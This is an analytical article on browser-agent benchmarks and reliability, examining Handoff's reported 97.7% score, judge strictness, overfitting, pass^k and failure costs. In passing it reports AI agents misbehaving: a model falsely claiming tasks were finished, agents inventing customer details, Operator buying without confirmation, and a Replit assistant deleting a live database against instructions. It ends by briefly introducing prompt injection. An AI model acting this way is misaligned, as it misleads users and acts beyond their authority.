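### Reading and changing pages with code

When Yutori released n1, it argued that agents should work from what is visible on the page, because relying on the DOM does not carry over well from one site to another. Navigator n1.5, which followed six months later, can still work from the visible page by clicking and typing, but it can also read the DOM and run JavaScript, the programming language of web pages.

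Yutori demonstrates this on a Nike product page, where the task is to list the available sizes in each colour. Navigator n1.5 wrote a short program that found every size label and checked its style. The site crosses out or greys out sold-out sizes, so the program could return all 17 sizes with their availability at once. An agent that works only from screenshots has to inspect the page visually.

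In another Yutori demonstration, the agent used code to collect information from a crowded page in 5 steps instead of 22. With code, a long form took one minute instead of two. Fewer steps also mean fewer chances to fail. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the agent never recovers from an error, it completes about 80% of 22-step tasks and about 95% of 5-step tasks.

The company chose both demonstrations. Yutori has not reported n1.5's benchmark score with the code tools turned off, which would show how much the tools contributed.

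### Agents that write whole programs

Webwright, the Microsoft Research harness that gives a model only a terminal, relies on code for almost everything. Lu and colleagues built it in about 1,000 lines. The agent writes a script, starts a browser to run it, checks the results and revises the script. It can discard that browser and open a new one because its progress is saved in files rather than in the page.

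The model often reported that it had finished when it had not, so the harness makes it rerun its final script in an empty folder, save screenshots and pass its own review before it can stop. Long runs also produced more text than the model could take in, so the harness summarizes the history every 20 steps.

Under the automatic judge, Webwright scored 86.7% with GPT-5.4 and 84.7% with Claude Opus 4.7. Opus did better on the hard tasks, scoring 80.5% to GPT-5.4's 76.6%. GPT-5.4 took more steps on average (26.3 compared with 21.9) but cost $2.37 per task, compared with $6.09 for Opus.

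*CUAWright*, the later version, gives the best estimate of how much code helps when the model stays the same. GPT-5.4 scored about five points higher overall with code than with clicking. Its score barely changed on the easy tasks, from 89.9% to 90.3%, but rose from 76.6% to 88.8% on the hard ones. This makes sense, since short tasks have few steps for a program to save.

Five points is a useful gain for an agent that already completes more than 80% of tasks, but it is much smaller than the 27-point difference between Claude 3.5 and 3.7.

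### Browsers that sites block less often

If a visitor appears to be a program, a site may show a CAPTCHA or refuse to load. Signs can include an internet address that belongs to a data centre instead of a home, and technical details of the browser. Companies that sell browser agents try to avoid detection by sending traffic through other addresses and making their browsers look more ordinary.

TinyFish's *OpenAI Operator scores 43% on hard web tasks. We scored 81%* describes 40 failures in a run of all 300 tasks, though 40 failures would give a score of 86.7%, not 81%. Sites had blocked the agent in 12 of the 40 failures, and eight of the 40 were on Apartments.com. In a later run, the agent completed one of the blocked tasks after switching to another address.

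Twelve blocked tasks are 4% of the benchmark, so an agent blocked on them could not score above 96% however good its model was. Access varies a lot between providers, from about 73% to 90% of sites visited for the seven cloud browser services in Browser Use's *Benchmarks*. Browser Use came first, but it chose the 100 sites, all of which it had got into before.

The organisers' replacement of tasks on CAPTCHA-protected sites in November 2025 may also account for some of the improvement since then.

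### How Browser Use got to 97%

Browser Use combined several of these methods. Its open-source agent, using GPT-4o, completed 30.0% of the tasks in the 2025 study. A year later, the company reported 97% for its paid cloud agent. Another AI system had done much of the work in between.

Müller gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, access to Browser Use's testing platform and told it to improve the browser agent. In each cycle, Claude Code could study failed runs, change the harness and test the result. Each session went through 20 cycles on its own, and the company ran many sessions in parallel and kept the most promising versions. The record of one run can be millions of tokens long, so Browser Use built a tool that shows it at three levels of detail. Claude Code could start from a summary and open the full record only where something had gone wrong.

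The largest improvement came when Claude Code turned the harness into a coding agent. The old version had tools for actions such as clicking and typing. The new one could also write Python to read a page's source and extract data. Müller thinks this suits language models better because it is closer to what they saw in training. The rest came from fixing hundreds of unusual cases and using a browser that sites were less likely to detect.

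The company also replaced the judge. Müller argues that a judge relying on screenshots will treat data collected by code as invented, because the data may never appear on the screen. Browser Use's judge is itself an agent, built with Anthropic's tools. Müller says the team aligned it with human judges but gives no agreement rate.

Browser Use's judge assesses the agent's final answer, which the OSU NLP Group tells developers to leave out, and gives the outcome more weight than the method. If the task is to list drip coffee makers on sale for $25 to $60, an agent could download the listings for every coffee maker and select the right ones in Python. Browser Use's judge could pass the run because the list is correct, but WebJudge would probably fail it because the agent never set the price filter on the site.

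Browser Use's standard is arguably closer to what a user wants, and it is stricter in one respect because it counts a wrong price in the answer as a failure. But its 97% can't be ranked against Handoff's 97.7%, and nobody has published a human evaluation of the same runs.

### Could developers have tuned their agents to the 300 tasks?

Müller acknowledges that a loop of this kind tends to overfit by finding fixes for particular tasks that do not help with others. For example, an agent might learn a rule about where to find one shop's size menu. Müller says that most of the time needed to merge changes was spent rejecting such fixes.

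Browser Use's main safeguard was to split its tasks into a training set and a validation set that the loop could not access. The company also tested the improved agent on older datasets and reports better scores on all of them. These precautions are sensible, but Müller doesn't say how many of the 300 tasks were in the training set or how large the gains on the older datasets were, so readers can't compare progress on familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

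Repeated testing can also raise a score without any task-specific fixes. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of an agent, each with a 95% chance of completing any given task. If the developer runs each version once and reports only the best score, that score will average about 97%. A fresh run of the winning version would score about 95%.

Public recordings create another risk. TinyFish and Browser Use published their results on all 300 tasks, and TinyFish linked to a full record of each run. Outsiders can use this material to check the scores, but other developers can also use it as a guide to the sites. HAL encrypts the recordings it shares, which makes them less likely to end up in training data by accident. On another test, AssistantBench, Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which agents came across the correct answers online. Online-Mind2Web has no answer key to find, but a recording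 of a successful run shows which menus to open.

Tuning of this kind could have contributed at most roughly 15 points, the gap between the best agents and the clicking version of GPT-5.4, which ran in an ordinary harness. Microsoft's researchers had little reason to tune that version, because it was the baseline they wanted to beat. Better harnesses, web-specific training and fewer blocked sites must account for some of that gap. The judge could account for much of it too, since human evaluators scored Navigator n1 14 points higher than WebJudge did. The limit would be too low only if OpenAI's training data had included the tasks or recordings of them.

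Yutori's results on a second test also suggest that much of the recent progress is general. Yutori reports that between n1 and n1.5, Navigator gained 16 points on the expanded Navi-Bench and almost 19 on Online-Mind2Web. But Navi-Bench is Yutori's own test, so the company could have tuned its agent to both tests.

New tasks would give much better evidence. The organisers could write 300 that no developer has seen, with the same mix of lengths, and run the August version of Handoff on them. If it completed 282 or fewer (94%), chance would not easily explain the drop from 293. The new tasks might be harder, so the organisers should also run an agent that nobody has tuned to the benchmark, such as GPT-5.4 in a basic harness. If that agent scored about the same on both sets while Handoff's score fell, tuning would be the likely reason.

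Whenever the organisers replace outdated tasks, they could run a smaller version of this test on agents finished before the change. Changing the city or price in an existing task would take even less work, but it would catch only agents that had memorised a particular result. An agent that had learned the steps for a site could repeat them with a new price, so the organisers would also need tasks on websites outside the original 136.

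## Do other tests of web use give the same ranking?

Handoff came first on Online-Mind2Web but second to GPT-5.5 on WebTailBench v2, a Microsoft benchmark of 609 tasks on live websites. Hark published the WebTailBench result and one from its own internal test, on which Handoff came first.

| Agent | WebTailBench v2 | Hark's internal test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 72.3% | 75.2% |
| Handoff | 68.6% | 83.2% |
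| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.9% | 80.5% |

For both tests, Hark ran all three models in its own harness and used a language model as the judge. This is more even than Hark's comparison on Online-Mind2Web, where the rivals' scores came from different companies and judges. Any bias from the harness probably favours Handoff, since Hark developed the two together. That makes GPT-5.5's lead on WebTailBench more believable.

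The lead is about 22 tasks. A paired test would find it statistically significant if GPT-5.5 and Handoff had different results on fewer than roughly 120 tasks, which is possible but far from certain. Handoff's lead over Opus 4.8 is about 10 tasks, which is too small to show that Handoff is better.

### What WebTailBench contains

In *Fara-7B*, Awadallah, Lara and colleagues (2025) introduced WebTailBench because they thought existing tests measured navigation more than the ability to get something done. They point out that about a quarter of Online-Mind2Web's instructions simply ask an agent to "browse", "find" or "view" something, such as Marriott's credit cards. Only three of its tasks involve flights.

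WebTailBench has 11 categories with 48 to 80 tasks in each. Eight categories each cover one activity, usually on one site: shopping, flights, hotels, restaurants, leisure activities, tickets, property and jobs. The other three are shopping lists, price comparisons and tasks that combine information from several places. In one restaurant task, the agent has to reserve an outdoor table in Tallahassee between 5.30 and 8 pm on one of the next three weekends and mention a peanut allergy. One shopping list consists of a replacement key for a Yale lock and a graphite lubricant.

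A language model wrote the tasks from the addresses of busy web pages, and people then checked that each task was possible. Many tasks contain dates, so the first version was meant to stay valid only until the end of November 2025. In May 2026, Microsoft released version 2 with later dates and revised scoring criteria for all 609 tasks, according to the project's software page, *Fara-7B*.

Many tasks involve buying or booking something, but the agent has no payment card and often no name or address to enter. The researchers want it to stop at what they call a critical point, just before it gives away personal information or does something hard to reverse. The first judge sometimes failed agents for stopping there, which rewarded those that made up a customer's details. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (*Fara-1.5*, 2026) corrected this in an intermediate version, v1.5.

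### Why scores there are about 30 points lower

Handoff scored 97.7% on Online-Mind2Web and 29 points lower on WebTailBench. Early results don't suggest that harder tasks explain the gap. Awadallah and colleagues reported that in 2025 GPT-5 scored 57.7% on Online-Mind2Web and 60.4% on WebTailBench. Their own small model, Fara-7B, also did slightly better on WebTailBench.

Microsoft has since changed the judge. In April 2026 it made the stricter Universal Verifier the official judge for WebTailBench. Rosset and colleagues used that judge to rescore existing runs on both benchmarks:

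| Agent and benchmark | Benchmark's earlier judge | Universal Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Online-Mind2Web | 62.0% | 48.6% |
| GPT-5, WebTailBench | 62.5% | 39.9% |
| Fara-7B, Online-Mind2Web | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Fara-7B, WebTailBench | 39.6% | 23.2% |

When the same judge scored both benchmarks, GPT-5 scored about nine points lower on WebTailBench than on Online-Mind2Web, and Fara-7B scored seven points higher. WebTailBench may be somewhat harder for strong agents, but these results don't suggest that the tasks alone would cause a 30-point gap.

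The Universal Verifier is also stricter than human judges, and humans judged Handoff on Online-Mind2Web. In a sample of 140 WebTailBench runs by Fara-7B, the verifier failed 32% of the runs that expert annotators had passed and passed only 1% of those they had failed. At those error rates, an agent that human judges passed on every task would score 68%, almost exactly Handoff's score. The rates can't apply unchanged to the newest agents, because GPT-5.5 scored above 68%. But if Hark used the official judge, its strictness could account for much of the gap.

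The choice of measure also matters, because the Universal Verifier gives each run two results that can differ. For the process score, it writes a list of criteria for the task and divides the points earned by the points available. A run succeeds on process if it earns at least 80%. For the outcome score, the verifier decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product but can't add it to the cart because of a login page can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome.

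*Fara-1.5* reports that an agent built on GPT-5.4 scored 79.6% for process and 57.4% for outcome on WebTailBench v1.5. Handoff's 68.6% would therefore look strong as an outcome score and rather weak as a process score. It is more likely to be an outcome score, because that is the default in Microsoft's software and because a process score of 72.3% would put GPT-5.5 seven points behind GPT-5.4.

Blocked sites may lower the scores further. Microsoft warns that many of the airlines, retailers and ticket sellers in WebTailBench block ordinary automated browsers, and recommends Browserbase's service to get around the blocks. Online-Mind2Web has replaced many of its tasks on such sites.

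The number of steps in a task seems to matter less than one might expect. In 2025, GPT-5 completed 67% of the price comparisons and 66% of the shopping lists, both of which take several steps, but only 34% of the single-site property searches. A property search can specify a price range, a street, a number of bedrooms, a garage and good schools, and the agent has to meet all of these criteria.

### Where the rankings differ

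Microsoft has tested seven agents on both Online-Mind2Web and WebTailBench v1.5. The three Fara1.5 models are small and learned mainly from recordings of the GPT-5.4 agent. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters. WebJudge scored the Online-Mind2Web runs, and the Universal Verifier scored the WebTailBench runs.

| Agent | Online-Mind2Web | WebTailBench v1.5, outcome |
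|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 agent | 83.4% | 57.4% |
| Fara1.5-27B | 72.3% | 40.2% |
| Fara1.5-9B | 63.4% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5 | 57.7% | 45.1% |
| Fara1.5-4B | 57.3% | 27.4% |
| o3 | 55.4% | 35.0% |
| Fara-7B | 34.1% | 24.1% |

The best and worst agents are the same on both benchmarks, but the agents between them rank differently. GPT-5 is almost 15 points behind Fara1.5-27B on Online-Mind2Web but five points ahead of it on WebTailBench. o3 also ranks below Fara1.5-9B on Online-Mind2Web and above it on WebTailBench.

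One possible reason is that the small models learned to navigate websites from GPT-5.4's recordings without picking up as much of its general knowledge and judgement. Another is that the Universal Verifier, unlike WebJudge, penalises false statements in the agent's final answer. Both could be true, and separating their effects would require scoring all the runs with the same judge.

Between Fara-7B and Fara1.5-9B, Microsoft's score also rose much more on Online-Mind2Web (29 points) than on WebTailBench (8 points), which tests tasks that people want done.

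### Tests that developers write themselves

Hark's internal test may well be closer to its customers' needs than either public benchmark. But a company that writes both the training tasks and the test tasks can easily make them alike, even if no task appears in both.

*Fara-1.5* gives an unusually clear example. Microsoft's researchers built six simulated applications, including a mail program and a calendar. Fara-7B, which had trained only on the open web, completed 19% of the test tasks in these applications. Fara1.5-9B, which had trained on other tasks in the same six applications, completed 72%, and the GPT-5.4 agent that had supplied its training recordings completed 79%. The gap between Fara1.5-9B and the GPT-5.4 agent was much wider on WebTailBench, where Fara1.5-9B's outcome score was little more than half of the other agent's.

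Yutori also does best on its own tests. Navi-Bench v2 consists of everyday consumer tasks on real websites, such as finding a free table on OpenTable or a deal on Craigslist. The second version added property sites and online shops. On Westworld's simulated sites, an agent can place an order without buying anything. Yutori published these scores three months before Hark previewed Handoff:

| Agent | Navi-Bench v2 | Westworld |
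|---|---|---|
| Navigator n1.5 | 88.0% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.5% | 90.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.0% | 88.0% |
| Navigator n1 | 72.0% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 63.0% |

Navigator n1.5 comes first on both of Yutori's tests, Navi-Bench v2 and Westworld, though its 88.0% on Navi-Bench v2 is about nine points below its 97.3% on Online-Mind2Web. The older Navigator n1 beats GPT-5.4 on both of Yutori's tests but is 14 points behind it on Online-Mind2Web, where OpenAI tested its own model. Westworld also has little room left for higher scores, with six of the seven agents within seven points of each other.

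Claude scored about five points higher than GPT-5.5 on both Hark's internal test and Navi-Bench v2, another company's own test, although the two companies tested different versions of Claude. On WebTailBench v2, GPT-5.5 scored about five points higher than Claude. All three results can be correct, since Claude may be better at consumer searches and GPT-5.5 at the more varied tasks in WebTailBench.

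### Checking the site instead of the screenshots

Some of the shopping tasks in Navi-Bench v2 take place in shops that run on Shopify, a platform for online stores. After the agent finishes, a program reads the contents of the cart from the shop's records, which ordinary visitors can't access.

Suppose the task is to put two pairs of black running shoes in size 9 in the cart. A human reviewer sees the product page with black and size 9 selected, then a pop-up notice that the cart has been updated. Unless a screenshot shows the full cart, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent succeeded. The site may have reset the size to 8 when the agent changed the colour, or the agent may have clicked the button twice and added four pairs. The program can catch these errors by comparing the request with the cart record, which gives the exact product, size and quantity.

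This method also works for anything else that leaves a record. In Microsoft's simulated applications, a program compares the database before and after the run and lists every row that changed. A language model then decides whether these are exactly the changes the task required. If the agent added the right meeting to the calendar but also deleted another one, the comparison shows both changes. The researchers found fewer wrong labels with this method than with the Universal Verifier, and they use it whenever they can simulate a task.

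However, someone has to write the check, and it can be wrong. A rigid check can reject a reasonable alternative, such as an equally cheap product that the check's writer overlooked. When Yutori generated training tasks for its August 2026 model, it had agents attempt them to find checks that passed bad runs or failed good ones. It also looked for runs that reached the right final state by a route the task was not meant to allow.

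Most outside testers cannot read the records of a real bank or airline. They have to find evidence in the browser or build a copy of the site, which may be easier to use than the original.

### ClawBench and the final request

ClawBench takes the second approach. It has 153 everyday tasks on 144 live platforms across 15 areas of life. The tasks include many of the final steps that Online-Mind2Web mostly avoids, such as applying for a job or sending an email.

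Agents work on the real sites, but software monitors the browser's requests and intercepts the last one. In one task, the agent searches Indeed for a senior software engineering job in Toronto and applies to the top result, using the details of a fictional applicant. When the agent submits the application, the browser tries to send it to a known address on Indeed's servers. The software detects the address and intercepts the request, so the employer doesn't get a fake application.

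An intercepted request is strong evidence that the agent reached the last step, because the browser would not normally send it from an earlier page. The request also contains what the agent typed. If the task is to send an email with a given subject line, a checker can read the subject in the request instead of in a screenshot.

The method can't show what the site would have done next, such as whether a shop would have refused the card or an airline would have raised the fare. The testers also need to know the address of the final request in advance and update it when the site changes.

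### Longer tasks

*Odysseys* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 200 long web tasks, like planning a holiday by going back and forth between airlines, hotels and maps. The tasks are based on real people's browsing sessions and carried out on the live web. The paper argues that existing tests mostly use short tasks on a single site, which the best models have almost mastered. It also considers a single pass or fail too crude for long tasks, so it grades each one on an average of 6.1 criteria.

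*Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) reports how one agent did on three of these benchmarks, first alone and then in a team. The agent used Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model. In the team, Claude Opus 4.6 acted as manager and gave parts of the task to several copies of the agent.

| Benchmark | One agent | Team with a manager |
|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | 52.2% | 55.6% |
| WebTailBench v2 | 20.8% | 29.5% |
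| Odysseys | 8.5% | 34.0% |

On its own, the agent completed about half of the tasks on Online-Mind2Web but fewer than one in ten on Odysseys. Using a team of agents made little difference to the success rate on Online-Mind2Web and increased the typical time per task by about 80%. On Odysseys, the team quadrupled the success rate and cut the time by about a third. Long tasks often have parts that several agents can do at once, such as checking prices on different sites. A developer who tested only on Online-Mind2Web would have had good reason to abandon the team design.

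*HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026), published in December, is the newest and hardest of these tests. It contains 32 everyday projects collected from people with varied backgrounds. Each project consists of many subtasks spread across a simulated world of 70 web applications, and a full run can take thousands of steps. Later subtasks depend on earlier decisions, calculations and files, so an early mistake can spoil much of what follows. Programs check the final state of the applications, and other judges assess the agent's work against written criteria. Each project has an average of 195 criteria.

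The best model completed 31.5% of the subtasks in a minimal harness and 38.5% in a more capable one. No agent completed a whole project. Chua also reports that agents did much worse on subtasks within a full project than on the same subtasks attempted separately, even though the scoring was identical.

The HandsOffBench result is more relevant to large projects, such as having Handoff arrange a whole house move, than to single errands, such as ordering dinner. Most of the uses that Hark advertises are single errands, for which WebTailBench and ClawBench are more relevant.

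### What a nearly saturated test can still show

Yutori released its desktop model Navigator n2 in August 2026, a month after calling Online-Mind2Web essentially solved. It reported the model's results on five other tests instead, with scores from 65.2% to 85.3%, which leave room for improvement.

Online-Mind2Web can no longer rank the leading agents, but it still separates weaker ones. The three Fara1.5 models scored 57.3%, 63.4% and 72.3%, differences large enough to help someone choose a model small enough to run cheaply. A buyer can also use the test to rule agents out, since one that completes only 70% of these mostly simple tasks is unlikely to do well on harder ones.

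Developers can use Online-Mind2Web to catch faults in new versions of their agents. If an updated Handoff completed at least a dozen fewer tasks than the previous version, Hark would have good reason to look for the cause before releasing it.

Handoff and Navigator n1.5 complete almost the same number of tasks, which also makes their cost and speed easier to compare. Hark could support its claim about price by publishing Handoff's total cost for the 300 tasks, which would be directly comparable with Navigator's.

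## What does 97.7% say about reliability on the open web?

Handoff's 97.7% is an average over 300 different tasks, with one counted result for each. It doesn't show whether an errand that works today will work again next week, which users need to know. Two agents with the same average can differ widely in this respect. One might always complete the same 293 tasks and always fail the other seven, so its users would soon learn which tasks to avoid. Another might fail any task at random about one time in 43.

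### The best of four attempts, and four out of four

Researchers separate these cases by running each task several times. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If an agent succeeds on *c* of *m* attempts at a task, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

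where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. An agent that succeeds on three of five attempts has a pass@2 of 90% and a pass^2 of 30%. Testers then average over all the tasks.

*MolmoWeb*, by Gupta, Wolters and colleagues, reports pass@k on Online-Mind2Web for MolmoWeb-8B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, based on five attempts per task judged by WebJudge. The paper does not report pass^k, but it can be calculated from the paper's figures. For two attempts, pass^k is twice the single-attempt rate minus pass@2, or 2 × 35.3% − 48.5% = 22.1%. A longer version of the same formula gives the other values.

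| Attempts (*k*) | pass@k, reported | pass^k, calculated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.3% | 35.3% |
| 2 | 48.5% | about 22% |
| 3 | 55.8% | about 16% |
| 4 | 60.5% | about 13% |

In four attempts at each task, MolmoWeb would succeed every time on about 13% of the tasks, fail every time on about 40%, and have mixed results on nearly half.

Success also depends on the task. If every task had the same 35.3% chance of success on each attempt, the agent would succeed at least once in four attempts on about 82% of tasks, but it did so on only 60.5%. Some tasks are beyond this agent, and more attempts at them hardly help.

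WebJudge's mistakes probably make the agent look more erratic than it is. Under pass@4, a task counts as solved if any of four attempts passes, so each attempt gives WebJudge another chance to pass the task wrongly. But Gupta and colleagues allowed up to ten retries per run for technical errors, and a user would notice some of those errors.

Handoff's results have much less room to vary than MolmoWeb's. If its long-run average on these tasks is 97.7%, and attempts at the same task are independent, its pass^4 must lie between 91% and 97.7%. It would be at the lower end if every task were equally likely to fail, and at the upper end if the same few tasks always failed and the rest always succeeded.

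The right measure depends on the task. A user looking for a cheap flight could run four searches and keep the best result, if a person or program can tell which is best. That approach doesn't suit a dinner order, which the user wants placed only once. For a weekly grocery order that runs without supervision, pass^k is the right measure.

### Twenty errands in a row

The chance of at least one failure grows quickly with the number of tasks. If each task succeeds 97.67% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of completing 20 tasks without a failure is 0.9767²⁰, or about 62%. That is roughly a month of giving Handoff one errand every working day. For 30 tasks, the chance is about 49%.

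Even that figure is uncertain, because Handoff's average success rate is estimated from 300 tasks. The 95% confidence interval for its score runs from 95.3% to 98.9%, which would put the chance of 20 successes in a row between 38% and 80%.

The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, which may not be true. In the extreme case, seven of the 300 tasks would always fail and the rest would always work. A user who picked 20 different tasks at random would still complete them all about 61% of the time, almost the same as before. But if each user picked one task at random and ran it 20 times, 97.7% of users would never see a failure, and the others would see one on every run.

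Failures tied to websites would have a similar effect. Suppose that three of the benchmark's 136 sites always block the agent, and that each user relies on five of the sites, chosen at random. About 89% of users would never encounter a blocked site, but the other 11% would encounter one repeatedly and would reasonably call the product unreliable.

There is some evidence that other agents' failures cluster on particular sites. Eight of the 40 failures that TinyFish described were on Apartments.com. Nothing comparable is public for Handoff, so its users can't tell whether they face a small risk of failure on every site or a large one on a few.

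The other assumption is that users' tasks resemble the benchmark's, which mostly avoid logins, payments and heavily protected sites. Handoff scored 83.2% on Hark's internal test and 68.6% on WebTailBench v2. At those rates, the chance of completing five tasks in a row would be about 40% and 15%, respectively. The true figures are probably higher if Hark used a strict automatic judge, but the 62% is not a safe estimate for someone whose tasks look more like those in these two tests.

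### What Princeton's researchers measured

The Princeton-led group behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard is now working on reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed their approach from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where regulators ask how a system fails as well as how often. They define twelve measures in four groups:

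| Dimension | What it covers | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same result, similar steps and similar cost each time | Five runs of every task |
| Robustness | Coping with faults, changed data formats and rephrased requests | Deliberate faults, altered formats and five paraphrases of each task |
| Predictability | Confidence that matches the results | The agent rates its own confidence after finishing |
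| Safety | Keeping to rules, and limited harm when it breaks them | A language model reads the record of the run |

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. They did not test Handoff or use Online-Mind2Web. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, using files and reasoning through several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, with agents that change bookings and issue refunds. The team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

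Outcome consistency is the measure closest to pass^k. For a task with an observed success rate *p̂*, it is

consistency = (2*p̂* − 1)²

This equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Four successes in five attempts give 0.36. The researchers corrected an earlier version of the formula, which gave zero for every mixed result, after four readers pointed out the mistake, according to their *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

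The researchers' main finding is that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. In the tracker's table, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a task and so varies more between runs.

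The agents handled technical faults well, such as a tool timing out. Rephrasing a request without changing its meaning, as in "end my plan" for "cancel my subscription", caused some models much more trouble than others. This matters for Handoff because each Online-Mind2Web task has only one wording, which researchers have already checked for ambiguity, whereas real users type whatever comes to mind.

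In *New Paper*, a blog post about the study, the Princeton team calls its findings tentative but hopes they help explain why AI agents have had only a gradual economic effect despite doing so well on benchmarks. That is plausible, though cost, habit or company rules could also explain the slow effect.

The overall reliability score deserves some caution. It averages quite different measures, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of these is subjective and used only one harness per benchmark. An agent can also score well on consistency by failing the same tasks every time, which is largely why the least accurate agent in the tracker, at 16.7%, still scored 0.80 for outcome consistency.

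A high enough average success rate guarantees some outcome consistency, which is one part of reliability. If Handoff averaged 97.7% over repeated runs of the same tasks, its outcome consistency would have to be at least 0.91, higher than any agent's in the tracker. But that average wouldn't show whether Handoff can detect its own failures, or how much damage they do.

### What a failure costs

A success rate counts every failure equally, however serious. If an agent fails twice in 100 errands, the user might lose only a few minutes because it left out a filter both times, or $800 because it bought the wrong nonrefundable $400 flight both times, an average loss of $8 per errand.

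Rabanser and colleagues score safety as

safety = 1 − (chance of breaking a rule) × (average severity when it does)

with severities of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high. The result can look reassuring when the behaviour isn't. One agent in the tracker broke a rule on about 6% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.53, and still scored 0.97. The team therefore kept safety out of the overall score, so that good results elsewhere could not hide a rare disaster.

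On τ-bench, the newest models broke rules much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation in every model was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues cite two serious mistakes by real products. In a 2025 case, OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. In the other, an assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

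A test of 300 tasks is too small to rule out rare accidents of this kind. As a rule of thumb, if something never happens in *n* independent trials, its true rate is below 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. So even if all 300 tasks had ended in a purchase and none had gone wrong, the rate of wrong purchases could still be as high as 1%. To show that it was below one in 1,000, Hark would need about 3,000 purchases without a mistake.

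An agent can cause harm in a task that counts as a success. It might put the right headphones in the cart but also sign the user up for a newsletter, or change the user's home store while checking stock at another one. A reviewer checking the headphones could easily miss this, and the recording may not show it. Testers would have to compare the user's account before and after the run, as Microsoft's researchers do with the databases in their simulated applications.

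### Whether the agent notices that it failed

A failure does much less harm if the agent reports it. If the agent writes "I could not apply the price filter", the user can finish the job by hand instead of having to find the mistake in a wrong list presented as correct.

The Princeton study measures this ability in two ways. The first is calibration, meaning that an agent that states 80% confidence succeeds about 80% of the time. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. The second is discrimination, meaning that the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. An agent that completes 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help identify which tasks failed.

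To measure discrimination, the researchers compare every success with every failure and calculate how often the agent was more confident in the success. Guessing would give 0.5. The agents in the tracker scored between 0.54 and 0.75. The most accurate agent, at 80.0%, scored only 0.54, so its confidence barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones.

If Handoff were no better at this, its high success rate would make its failures easy to miss. It succeeded about 42 times for every failure on Online-Mind2Web, so users who checked every result would nearly always find that the work was fine, and most would soon stop checking. The benchmark can't show how Handoff does here, because submitters have to remove the agent's final message before judging.

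### Time and money

Success rates also ignore how long an agent takes. Xue and colleagues compared the number of steps an agent took on each task, *S*, with the number a person had needed, *Ŝ*, and averaged the ratio over the set *T* of tasks the agent completed:

*E* = (1 / |*T*|) × Σ (*S* / *Ŝ*)

A lower value is better. Operator's score of 2.6 reflects its habit of exploring sites, and the other agents scored about 1.

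The measure leaves out failed tasks, which take up much of the time. Operator, Claude Computer Use 3.7 and Browser Use took nearly twice as many steps on failed tasks as on successful ones, mostly because they repeated actions and ran into unexpected pop-ups. At Operator's success rate of 61.3%, that means about 2.3 times the steps of an average success for every task completed, counting failures. With the same pattern and a success rate of 97.7%, the figure would be only about 1.05, so users would waste very little time on failed attempts.

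Steps are also a poor guide to waiting time, since each one may involve a few seconds of reasoning or a minute of it.

Cost varies even more than steps. On the HAL page *Online Mind2Web*, GPT-5 in the SeeAct harness completed 42.3% of the tasks for $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use completed 40.0% for $1,577. According to the page, some of its costs are exactly double the true amount. Even if only the Claude figure is doubled, that run cost more than four times as much as the GPT-5 run and scored slightly lower. These agents are from 2025, but they show why a buyer needs to know cost and time as well as the success rate.

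### Logins and payments

Most of the errands Hark advertises need an account, and logging in adds several ways to fail that the benchmark barely tests. The site may send a security code to the user's phone, sign the agent out halfway through, or flag its browser as suspicious because it is new and runs in a data centre.

In the purchase Wong watched, Handoff's main protection was to leave the final confirmation to the user. Rabanser and colleagues argue that how reliable an agent needs to be depends on whether it has this kind of human check. An agent that fails one time in ten can still be a useful assistant if a person reviews the result before it takes effect, but it would be unacceptable if it acted alone.

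By that standard, 97.7% is probably good enough for shopping if the user confirms each order, but it would be a poor basis for letting an agent pay bills unattended. Even with a confirmation step, users may get out of the habit of reading orders before approving them after 40 correct ones in a row. An agent may also fail to ask for confirmation, as Operator did when it made an unauthorised purchase.

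### Sites that block agents

In Browser Use's test, cloud browser services accessed about 73% to 90% of the sites. If Handoff could open 90% of the sites its users chose and completed 97.7% of the tasks there, its overall success rate would be about 88%. With access to 73%, the rate would be about 71%.

These are illustrations, since Browser Use didn't sample the errands Handoff's customers run, and Handoff's own rate of access isn't public. The benchmark's organisers have removed many of the worst sites for access, so Handoff's score probably overstates how often it would get in elsewhere. Access to a site can also change over time. An agent that ordered dinner without trouble in October may find a CAPTCHA on the same page in November, and improving the model won't necessarily fix that.

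### Hidden instructions in web pages

Web pages can also contain text written to mislead an agent. A language model receives the user's request and the page's content together, and it has no fully reliable way to tell the user's instructions from text that only looks like them. Security researchers call attacks that exploit this weakness "prompt injection."

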